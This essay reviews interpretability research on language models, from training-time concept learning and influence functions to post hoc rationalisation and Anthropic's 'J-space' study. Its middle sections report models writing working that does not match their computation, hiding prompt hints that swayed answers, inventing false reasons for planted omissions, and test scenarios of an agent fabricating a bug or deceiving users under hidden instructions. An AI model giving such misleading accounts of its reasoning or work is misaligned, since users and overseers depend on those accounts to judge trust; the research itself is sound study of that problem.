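A probe on a finished model can show that a concept is readable, but not when training acted on it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for those periods at 19 checkpoints of two models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. They trained probes for 12 concepts, such as part of speech, and measured what share $\pi$ of the squared loss gradient lay in the probe's directions. If those directions take up $k$ of the activation's $d$ dimensions, random directions would be expected to capture $k/d$. They calculated

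$$\text{OE} = \log_2 \frac{\pi}{k/d}, \qquad \text{Concept Energy} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

where the control is a probe trained on random labels. If a concept takes up 1% of the dimensions and captures 4% of the gradient, while its control captures 2%, its Concept Energy is $2 - 1 = 1$.

Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's score rose fastest for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For some concepts it then fell while the probe's score stayed high, and for others it peaked again later. Learning would have looked like one steady process from the probe's score alone.

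In *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues tracked individual features through the training of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have about 160 and 410 million weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on four layers of the models at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and matched features between these checkpoints by comparing which tokens activated them.

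About 50 features in each model persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these "carriers", 73% in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M were present by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers arranged features in a hierarchy, placing a narrow feature below a broader one if it tended to be active on the same tokens. At step 1,000, the carriers and the features below them made up 31% of all active features in Pythia-160M and 23% in Pythia-410M. By the end of training, these shares had risen to 64% and 53%.

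A snapshot of the final model would include the same features but would not distinguish the old ones from newer ones in similar positions. The difference seems to matter, because ablating all the carriers together raised the loss of Pythia-160M by 0.90, which means that the probability it gave the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5 on average. Ablating a similar number of features with similar positions but shorter histories raised the loss by 0.57. The uncertainty ranges for these two results overlap, but the gap was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively.

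In Pythia-160M, practically all of the damage came from ablating 19 carriers that were hard to interpret, including some that respond to broken characters. Ablating the other 32, such as features for discourse markers, had almost no effect, so the carriers should not be thought of as a core of early, meaningful concepts. About a third of the carriers were also weakly active at step 0, before any training, so the model has them partly because of its random starting weights. Stecher and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they did not change the features' histories to see what would happen.

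### Tracing a concept to training examples

Checkpoints show when a structure appeared, but not which examples taught it. The direct way to find out would be to remove one example, retrain the model and compare, which is far too expensive to repeat for every example. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

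$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(z')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the case we want to explain, $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ is the weights, and $H$ describes the curvature of the average training loss. The product $H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$ estimates how the weights would change without $z$, and multiplying it by the gradient for $z'$ estimates how that change would affect the loss on $z'$. A high score means the model would do worse on $z'$ if it had never seen $z$.

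Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, and predicts that every wolf weighs $\theta$ kilograms. Training it on wolves of 30, 40, 40 and 50 kilograms with a squared-error loss gives $\theta = 40$. The estimate for training without the heaviest wolf is $40 + \frac{1}{4}(40 - 50) = 37.5$, whereas retraining would give 36.7.

The formula assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with real networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that for neural networks the scores approximate what is roughly the effect of giving an example less weight while keeping the model close to its current weights and outputs, not the effect of retraining from scratch.

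Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influential training examples contain what the model had to learn. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or mentioned both halves of a fact. They then studied cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found relevant sentences every time.

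Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top examples found by the most consistent method mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on facts, which was about 20%, by only three or four percentage points. A model may have learned much of what looks like factual knowledge from more general patterns, such as how often each name occurs.

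Ordinary influence scores also tend to be higher for examples that superficially resemble the test case. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the gradient for the output with the gradient for a concept's direction, so the score estimates which examples strengthened the concept rather than which made a particular sentence more likely. This requires having a direction for the concept first. They tested the method on models that became "evil" after further training on data such as bad medical advice. When they removed the highest-scoring examples and retrained, the trait became much weaker.

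Sometimes no small set of training examples accounts for what a model learned. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced the origins of induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence by making "B" more likely after "A B … A". Many of the most influential examples were repetitive code or one meaningless string repeated over and over. Removing high-influence examples, up to a tenth of the training set, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating such examples sped it up. The heads eventually reached similar strength either way. So the examples affected when the heads formed, but the heads seem to have formed at all because repetition is common throughout the training text.

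Biderman and colleagues point out that data seen later in training has more influence. An example's contribution to a particular training run is therefore different from what it would contribute if someone shuffled the data and trained again. Even a good score needs to specify which one it measures.

### A network assembled by chance

Suppose a random-number generator fills a network with weights that happen to match those of the trained wolf classifier exactly. The two networks would have the same activations and outputs for every photograph, and every probe and ablation would give the same results on both. If engineers trained both further on the same data with the same settings, the networks would stay identical.

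"It output 'wolf' because of the snow" is therefore as good an explanation for the random network as for the trained one, although only the trained network relies on snow because of its training photographs. This is a strong argument that a network's history is evidence about its mechanism and not part of it. A complete account of the mechanism would fully explain the network's outputs without mentioning its history.

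Influence functions are calculated from the finished weights and a data set, so the random network would get the same scores as the trained one, even though the photographs had no influence on it. The scores can help explain where a concept came from only if we already know that the network learned from those data.

Saphra's best examples fit this view. The finished classifier with the cancelled grey-sky number contains everything needed to show that the number has no effect on its output. Stecher and colleagues likewise measured the importance of their carriers by ablating features in finished models. They used the training history to choose which features to ablate together. This helps greatly in practice, because there are more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 51 features from the 2,408 that were active in Pythia-160M, and someone who studies only the finished model may never try the right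 combination.

### Does content depend on history?

On some philosophical theories, the two networks differ. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued, in different ways, that what a state represents depends on its function, which it gets from a history of evolution or learning. In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact double of him by chance. He held that the double would mean nothing by its words, because it had never learned them.

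If that is right, the trained network has a representation of snow but the random one does not, even though the matching part of each meets both of Freiesleben's conditions. An explanation that names a concept would then imply something about the network's past. It still would not have to describe that past in detail, just as a doctor can say that a heart pumps blood without explaining how hearts evolved.

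These theories are attractive mainly because they provide a standard for mistakes. Suppose the trained classifier's snow direction responds to white sand. The response is an error if the direction's function is to detect snow, but correct if its function is to detect light ground. The random network has no function, so it cannot get anything wrong in this sense.

A model's training history may do little to show whether it learned to detect snow or light ground, though, if the two always appeared together in training, as they did in the wolf photographs. Philosophers discuss the same problem with frogs, which snap at flies and also at other small dark moving things. The frogs' evolutionary history fits a "fly" detector about as well as a "small dark thing" detector.

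Many philosophers find it hard to believe that two physically identical systems could differ in whether they represent anything. This dispute makes no difference to predictions about a network's outputs, but it matters for deciding whether a strange output is a mistake relative to what the network represents or a correct response to a category we have misnamed.

### Could a model know its own learning history?

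A model's learning history is unusually accessible to researchers. Simon, Kunin and colleagues point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. But companies rarely release even a few checkpoints of their models, Saphra says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025).

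A model has no such record, because each training step overwrites the old weights, which are lost unless someone saved them. A language model and an identical double assembled by chance would be equally likely to give any particular account of their training, and the double's account would be false because it was never trained. The model could still know something about its training, just as ordinary people know things about their childhoods even though Davidson's double would falsely claim to remember one. Whether the model does know depends on whether training leaves traces that reliably lead to true reports.

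Most individual texts seem to leave only faint traces in a model. Biderman and colleagues cite tests on Pythia models in which outsiders barely did better than chance at telling whether a given passage had been in the training data. But a model may be able to recite a passage that it has seen many times.

A model can also learn about its training from documents, just as people learn their date of birth from others. Developers could train a model on a log of its own earlier training. Its answers about that training might then be true and well founded, but an outsider with the same log could give the same answers. People are not much better at remembering how they acquired a concept. Few adults could say which picture or story taught them what a wolf is.

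## Post hoc rationalisation

A model's false account of why it gave a particular answer can do more harm than a false account of its training, which few people will act on. People use a model's explanation of an answer to decide whether to trust that answer.

### What makes a reason a rationalisation

A stated reason is a post hoc rationalisation of an output if it meets three conditions:

1. The model, or somebody else, offers it as the reason for the output.
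2. It would justify the output, or at least make it look sensible.
3. It did not help to produce the output.

The definition does not depend on timing. Ribeiro and colleagues' highlighting of the snow was post hoc but not a rationalisation, and a reason can also come before the answer without affecting it.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case of post hoc rationalisation in Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate unaided, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the result was 4. The model's written working gave the cosine as 0.8 and arrived at 4. When the researchers traced the model's internal features, they found that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. If the user suggested a different number, the working led to that number. In a similar task that needed the square root of 64,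 the model calculated 8 whatever the user suggested.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer, and the model then wrote reasoning for the wrong answer. Some of this reasoning used false premises that supported the answer, some used true premises that didn't support it, and much of it used false premises that didn't support it either.

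A rationalisation is a lie only if the speaker believes that the real cause was something else. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) contrasts lying with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions confidently give false explanations of their own behaviour and believe them. To show that a model was lying, researchers would have to show that it represented the real cause but gave a different one.

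A rationalisation can still be useful, for instance to someone looking for hypotheses. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) proposes crediting models with generating a rationale in such cases, but not with explaining the decision.

### Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers

Healthy people rationalise too. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of experiments in which researchers controlled an influence on people's behaviour and then asked them to explain what they had done.

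In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. In another experiment, people who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

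Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, without observing what did cause it. They pointed out that observers who had only heard a description of an experiment often gave the same reasons as the participants. On this view, people's explanations are correct only when their general theories happen to fit the case.

Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that participants had some access to what had influenced them. In 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking experiment. If shoppers looked from left to right and switched to the next pair whenever it seemed at least as good, they would tend to choose a pair on the right.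 Position would then have affected their choices only by setting the order of comparison, and they would have been correct to say they were judging quality.

People can also report what influenced them much more accurately than the shoppers did. Morris and colleagues (2025) found that the importance people said they gave to different features of a choice correlated at about 0.80 with the importance their choices revealed. It is therefore more useful to ask when people can report their influences than whether they can, and the same goes for models.

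### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers also traced the two paths, an estimate and a last digit, that Claude Haiku 3.5 combines when it adds 36 and 59:

- **Rough size.** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised table.

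The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, because any estimate between 90 and 100 is closer to 95 than to 85 or 105.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This method, which children learn at school, would justify the answer but does not match the circuit. The circuit gets the tens digit from the estimate rather than by carrying a 1.

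Researchers could test which of the two methods a model uses by replacing the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with one for "ends in 1 plus ends in 2". The last digit would become 3, with nothing to carry. A model that used the school method would then answer 83, because the tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, while a model that combined the last digit with an estimate of about 92 would answer 93.

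Anthropic's researchers made a similar swap in a citation, where the same last-digit feature was helping the model predict the year 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This confirms that the feature sets the last digit, but the school method would also give 1998, since 9 + 9 carries a 1 too. The evidence against carrying therefore comes from the traced circuit, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

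This kind of mismatch is unsurprising given how language models learn. In the training text, "95" follows "36 + 59 =", so gradient descent strengthens whatever weights make "95" more likely, regardless of the method. People usually describe carrying when they write about how they added two numbers, so the model learns to write about carrying. Next-token training never compares this description with the circuit, and the training text could not have described the circuit because nobody had discovered it. Anthropic similarly explains that the model learns to explain sums by simulating human explanations but has to learn to do the sums directly. Human feedback would probably not correct the mismatch, since people who rate answers can't see the circuit and would find carrying convincing.

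There is no sign that the model was lying, because nothing suggests that it could describe its two paths. It may also have treated the question as a request for working that someone could check, like a pupil who remembers an answer and writes out the steps for the teacher. But it wrote in the first person and the past tense, so most readers would take the reply as a report of what it had done.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

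Tracing a circuit takes hours, even for a short prompt. A quicker method is to put a known influence in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it, much as Nisbett and Wilson did with the stockings.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts containing cues that favoured a particular answer. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was A. In others, the user suggested an answer. These cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote step-by-step arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 of these arguments and found only one that mentioned the cue.

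In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

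In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or relied on deference to the user or an authority (53.9%).

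In a second analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which these models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer to the user. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who reads only the answers would therefore see many more apparent rationalisations than someone who also reads the reasoning.

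These rates are less precise than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases using three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For some hints, the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. It is easy to find a mention of the professor's opinion but harder to judge whether the model presents that opinion as a reason for its answer.

A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation is also not necessarily rationalising. It might choose an answer to a chemistry question partly because of the professor's hint and partly because of the chemistry, then mention only the chemistry. Its explanation would be incomplete, but the stated reason would have influenced the answer. The explanation would be a rationalisation only if the chemistry had contributed nothing, which the usual hint test does not check.

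Hint tests are becoming less useful because newer models seldom follow the hints. Mayne and colleagues call this a "vanishing signal problem". Researchers have nothing to score if a model ignores every hint, but the model could still rationalise its answers to ordinary questions.

### Planting a reason in the model's own reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the cause of the answer in the model's reasoning instead of the prompt. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. Then they inserted a sentence into the reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave him out. One extreme reason was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. A plausible one was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Afterwards,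 they asked the models why Einstein was not on the list.

The averages over 50 such questions were:

| Model | Extreme: item still listed | Extreme: reason disclosed | Plausible: item still listed | Plausible: reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% | 5% | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

Without the inserted sentence, the models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the sentence had a large effect. This also shows that written reasoning sometimes affects a model's answer. When the models didn't disclose the sentence, they usually invented another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. Inventing a reason is much closer to rationalisation than leaving out a hint is, because the researchers knew that the inserted sentence had removed Einstein from the list.

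The disclosure rates may be too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers report 30,000 follow-up answers, the same as the number of lists with an inserted sentence. They therefore seem to have asked the question even when the item was still on the list and there was no omission to explain.

The models may have been lying. Qwen3-235B disclosed the plausible reason 71% of the time but the extreme one only 18%, and these rates should have been similar if it simply had no access to its earlier reasoning. Hao and colleagues also found that directions associated with deception and sycophancy were strongly active while the models made up explanations. This is some evidence of lying, but such directions might respond to any awkward question about a mistake. The model might also have treated the outburst about humans as text that was not its own, and looked for a reason that fitted its usual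 behaviour.

### Accurate reports of random preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models don't always rationalise. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess, then asked the models to describe those preferences.

The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each attribute $i$, they drew a random weight $w_i$ between −100 and 100. Macbeth always chose the flat with the higher total

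$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the flat's score on that attribute. If his weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the other attributes were equal, he would prefer a flat scoring 0.6 and 0.1 (a total of 44) to one scoring 0.9 and 0.8 (a total of 40).

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing them how heavily the decision-maker weighed each attribute. They then had the models make new choices and used those to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

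The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain this, because the models were as likely to have learned a preference for low ceilings as for high ones. The models also could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices, because the conversations in which they reported the weights contained no choices. The researchers put the same questions to the original models, whose reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

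A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, so the reports were informative but often wrong. Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, close to the best human result. The experiment covered only choices that depend on a weighted sum, and the models reported their general preferences, not the cause of a particular decision.

It is also unclear how the models produced the reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that training on the choices may also have taught the models to describe the preferences without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) likewise note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. For instance, the models may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings and used this both to choose for him and to describe him. In that case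 they were not introspecting in a strong sense, but they were not rationalising either, because the reason they reported did guide the choices.

Applying Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers to models gives a less encouraging result. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, self-explanations removed 30 to 36% of prediction errors, averaged by model family, and explanations from outside models removed 28 to 33%. Self-explanations were better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Most of their value for prediction therefore came from information that a capable outside model could also supply.

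### A two-way test

These experiments suggest a test for rationalisation:

1. Change the claimed cause and keep everything else the same. If the output stays the same, the claimed cause probably did not help to produce it.
2. Change the real cause. If the output changes but the explanation does not report the new cause, the explanation does not track what produced the output.

Plunkett and colleagues in effect carried out the second step when they gave the models random preferences, and the models' reports partly matched those preferences. The claim that the wolf classifier relies on muzzles would fail both steps. Changing the muzzle doesn't change the label, and replacing the snow with grass changes the label while the explanation still mentions only muzzles.

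Researchers have to check whether an explanation correctly reports what influenced the answer, because an explanation can change in response to an influence and still misreport it. In the cosine example, the working changed whenever the user suggested a different result, because it had to lead to a different number. But it still presented the cosine as the outcome of a calculation and never mentioned that the suggestion had determined it.

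In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a model how its answer would change without a hint, then removed the hint to see whether the model was right. They also tested how the answer and the explanation were connected inside a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to answer such questions. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing it would change the answer to only one of them. They copied activations from one question to the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, so activations that mattered for the answer generally also mattered for the explanation.

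Some correlation is expected, since the model reads the same question both to answer it and to explain the answer. The correlation was 0.53 in a model that Guo and colleagues had trained on explanations without keeping its other behaviour stable. The higher figure is therefore good evidence that the explanation and the answer shared more of their internal causes, at least for this kind of hint.

The first step can give the wrong result when an output has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a model recommends a heart scan and cites high blood pressure, but the patient also has chest pain, which would have been enough by itself. Lowering the blood pressure in the record would not change the recommendation, even if high blood pressure had contributed to it. A researcher could check this by removing the chest pain from the record and then lowering the blood pressure again.

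Finding the real cause of a model's decision is harder in ordinary use than in an experiment where researchers have planted it. A rejected loan applicant who is told that her income was too low can ask the lender to run the model again with a higher income. If the model rejects her again, she has good reason to doubt the explanation, but she still doesn't know why it rejected her.

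## Which internal concepts a language model can put into words

Claude Haiku 3.5 may have described the school method of addition because it couldn't put its real method into words. Research on later Claude models suggests that a language model can report only some of what it represents. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal states that make a model more likely to say particular words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). These states make up a small part of the model's activations but had a large effect on its reports and on reasoning that it didn't write down. The team works at Anthropic and mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

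### The Jacobian lens

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, $W_U$, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a list from an earlier layer disposes the model to say, either immediately or later in the text. It works as follows:

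1. Run a prompt through the model and take the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.
2. Calculate how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change each number in the final layer, at the same position and at every later position $t'$. These derivatives form a table called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the tables over all such pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. If $L$ is the final layer, $p$ stands for a prompt and $N$ is the total number of tables, the average is

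$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t' \ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

4. To read a new activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and finish with the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The reading is the list of tokens with the highest scores.

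The averaging in step 3 separates the model's general disposition to say a word from how it uses a concept in one prompt. Suppose a small push in some direction raises the score for "8" by 3 in a question about spiders' legs but doesn't change it in the other 999 prompts. The same push raises the score for "spider" by 1 in half of the prompts. On the legs question alone, the direction seems to mean "8". On average over all 1,000 prompts, the push raises the score for "8" by 0.003 and the score for "spider" by 0.5, so the lens assigns the direction the word "spider".

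An older method, the tuned lens, is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer, and it tends to skip intermediate steps. On a question where the intermediate step was "Mars" and the answer was "red", the tuned lens already gave "red" 38% of the way through the model's layers, while the J-lens showed "Mars" first.

### The J-space

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the matching row of $W_U J_\ell$. A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so a mixture of enough vectors could reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space as all the points of the form

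$$\sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

where $v_w$ is the vector for token $w$, $S$ is the set of tokens in the mixture, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the nearest such point, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

About 25 vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, but they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Many are near-synonyms, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words appeared in the readings at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. The readings are mostly noise before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mainly show the next token.

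### Report and control

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the reading just before the answer. They then swapped the concept for another. If $V$ holds the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and $c = V^{+}h$ gives the amount of each in the activation ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), the swap is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

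where $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts. For example, amounts of 5 and 1 become 1 and 5, and the rest of the activation stays the same. The model then named rugby.

This result is not very surprising, since the lens selects vectors for their effect on what the model says. A better test compares the J-space component of a concept's representation with the remainder. The researchers recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up only 6 or 7% of the variance of the difference. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. The 5% fell to zero when they also held the relevant J-space amounts at their normal values. The J-space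 component also did much better in a concept injection test, in which the model had to name a concept the researchers had added to its activations.

The model has some control over these contents. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" appeared in the readings. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Both times, the model wrote only the copied sentence.

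The control is imperfect. Mentioning a concept brought it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to think about it. Telling the model not to think about the concept didn't reduce its presence compared with a mention, but telling the model that the concept was irrelevant did.

Instructions also seem to have little effect outside the J-space. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, "Python" rose in the readings, but a probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely responded. The same probe responded strongly to real Python code.

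### Reasoning without writing

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions it. "Spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

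Swaps of unspoken concepts, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swaps of answers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number. If the vector for "ant" simply contained some of the answer "6", both kinds of swap should work at the same depth.

The researchers also built probes for the unspoken concepts without using the lens. On 90 questions, swapping only the J-space component of a probe changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, though this component explained just 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the rest of the probe did so 28% of the time, or 6% when they held the J-space amounts fixed. These results are stronger evidence than the naming of sports, because the researchers built the lens to find words the model might say, which does not guarantee that the model reasons with them.

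### One concept in many tasks

If a system can combine a concept with others, it should be able to use that concept in more than one task, as Camp's dogs showed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way each time changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan.

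That example is among the best cases. The full study included 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 succeeded. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. The number swaps may have failed because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or because its representation of a number doesn't align with the vector for the number's name.

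### Tasks that bypass the J-space

A model can use information without using the reportable version of it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and separately gave it passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. They set several tasks on each passage and made the same swap for every task. In these examples, they swapped Spanish for French, and line lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties:

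| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish | Spanish |
| State the line length | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the line length | F | S |
| Continue with line breaks | breaks at about the right place | no change |

"Spanish" appeared in the readings during all the language tasks, but the model did not rely on it to continue the passage. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model would therefore keep writing in Spanish, but would call the language French if asked.

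For the line length, by contrast, numbers appeared in the readings when a question required the length, but not while the model was only breaking lines. So a concept outside the J-space can enter it when a task requires it. The researchers do not know what mechanism controls this.

They also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to say next. With the widest band, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to near zero. The model did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. At translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets, it did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably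 because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

The division between the two groups is unclear. Anthropic lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, but the model did badly on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer choices. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

### Counterfactual reflection training

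If a model reasons with concepts it could report, then training it to say different things about a situation should change what it does there, even when nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They let the model start on 10,000 tasks and cut each attempt off at a random turn.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
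3. They had the model write a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles from the training example.
4. They trained the model on the reflections alone, not on how to continue the tasks.

During testing, nobody asked the model to reflect. One test placed it in 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked for a progress report. The other gave it 100 professional roles with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readings, so the researchers ablated the vectors for words of this kind and ran the tests again:

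| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, with ablation | After training, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, ablation removed most of the improvement and left the untrained model's score unchanged, so the new concepts seem to have caused the improvement. In the second test, ablation made both the trained and untrained models worse, and about three-quarters of the gap between them remained, so much of that improvement must have come from something other than the new concepts.

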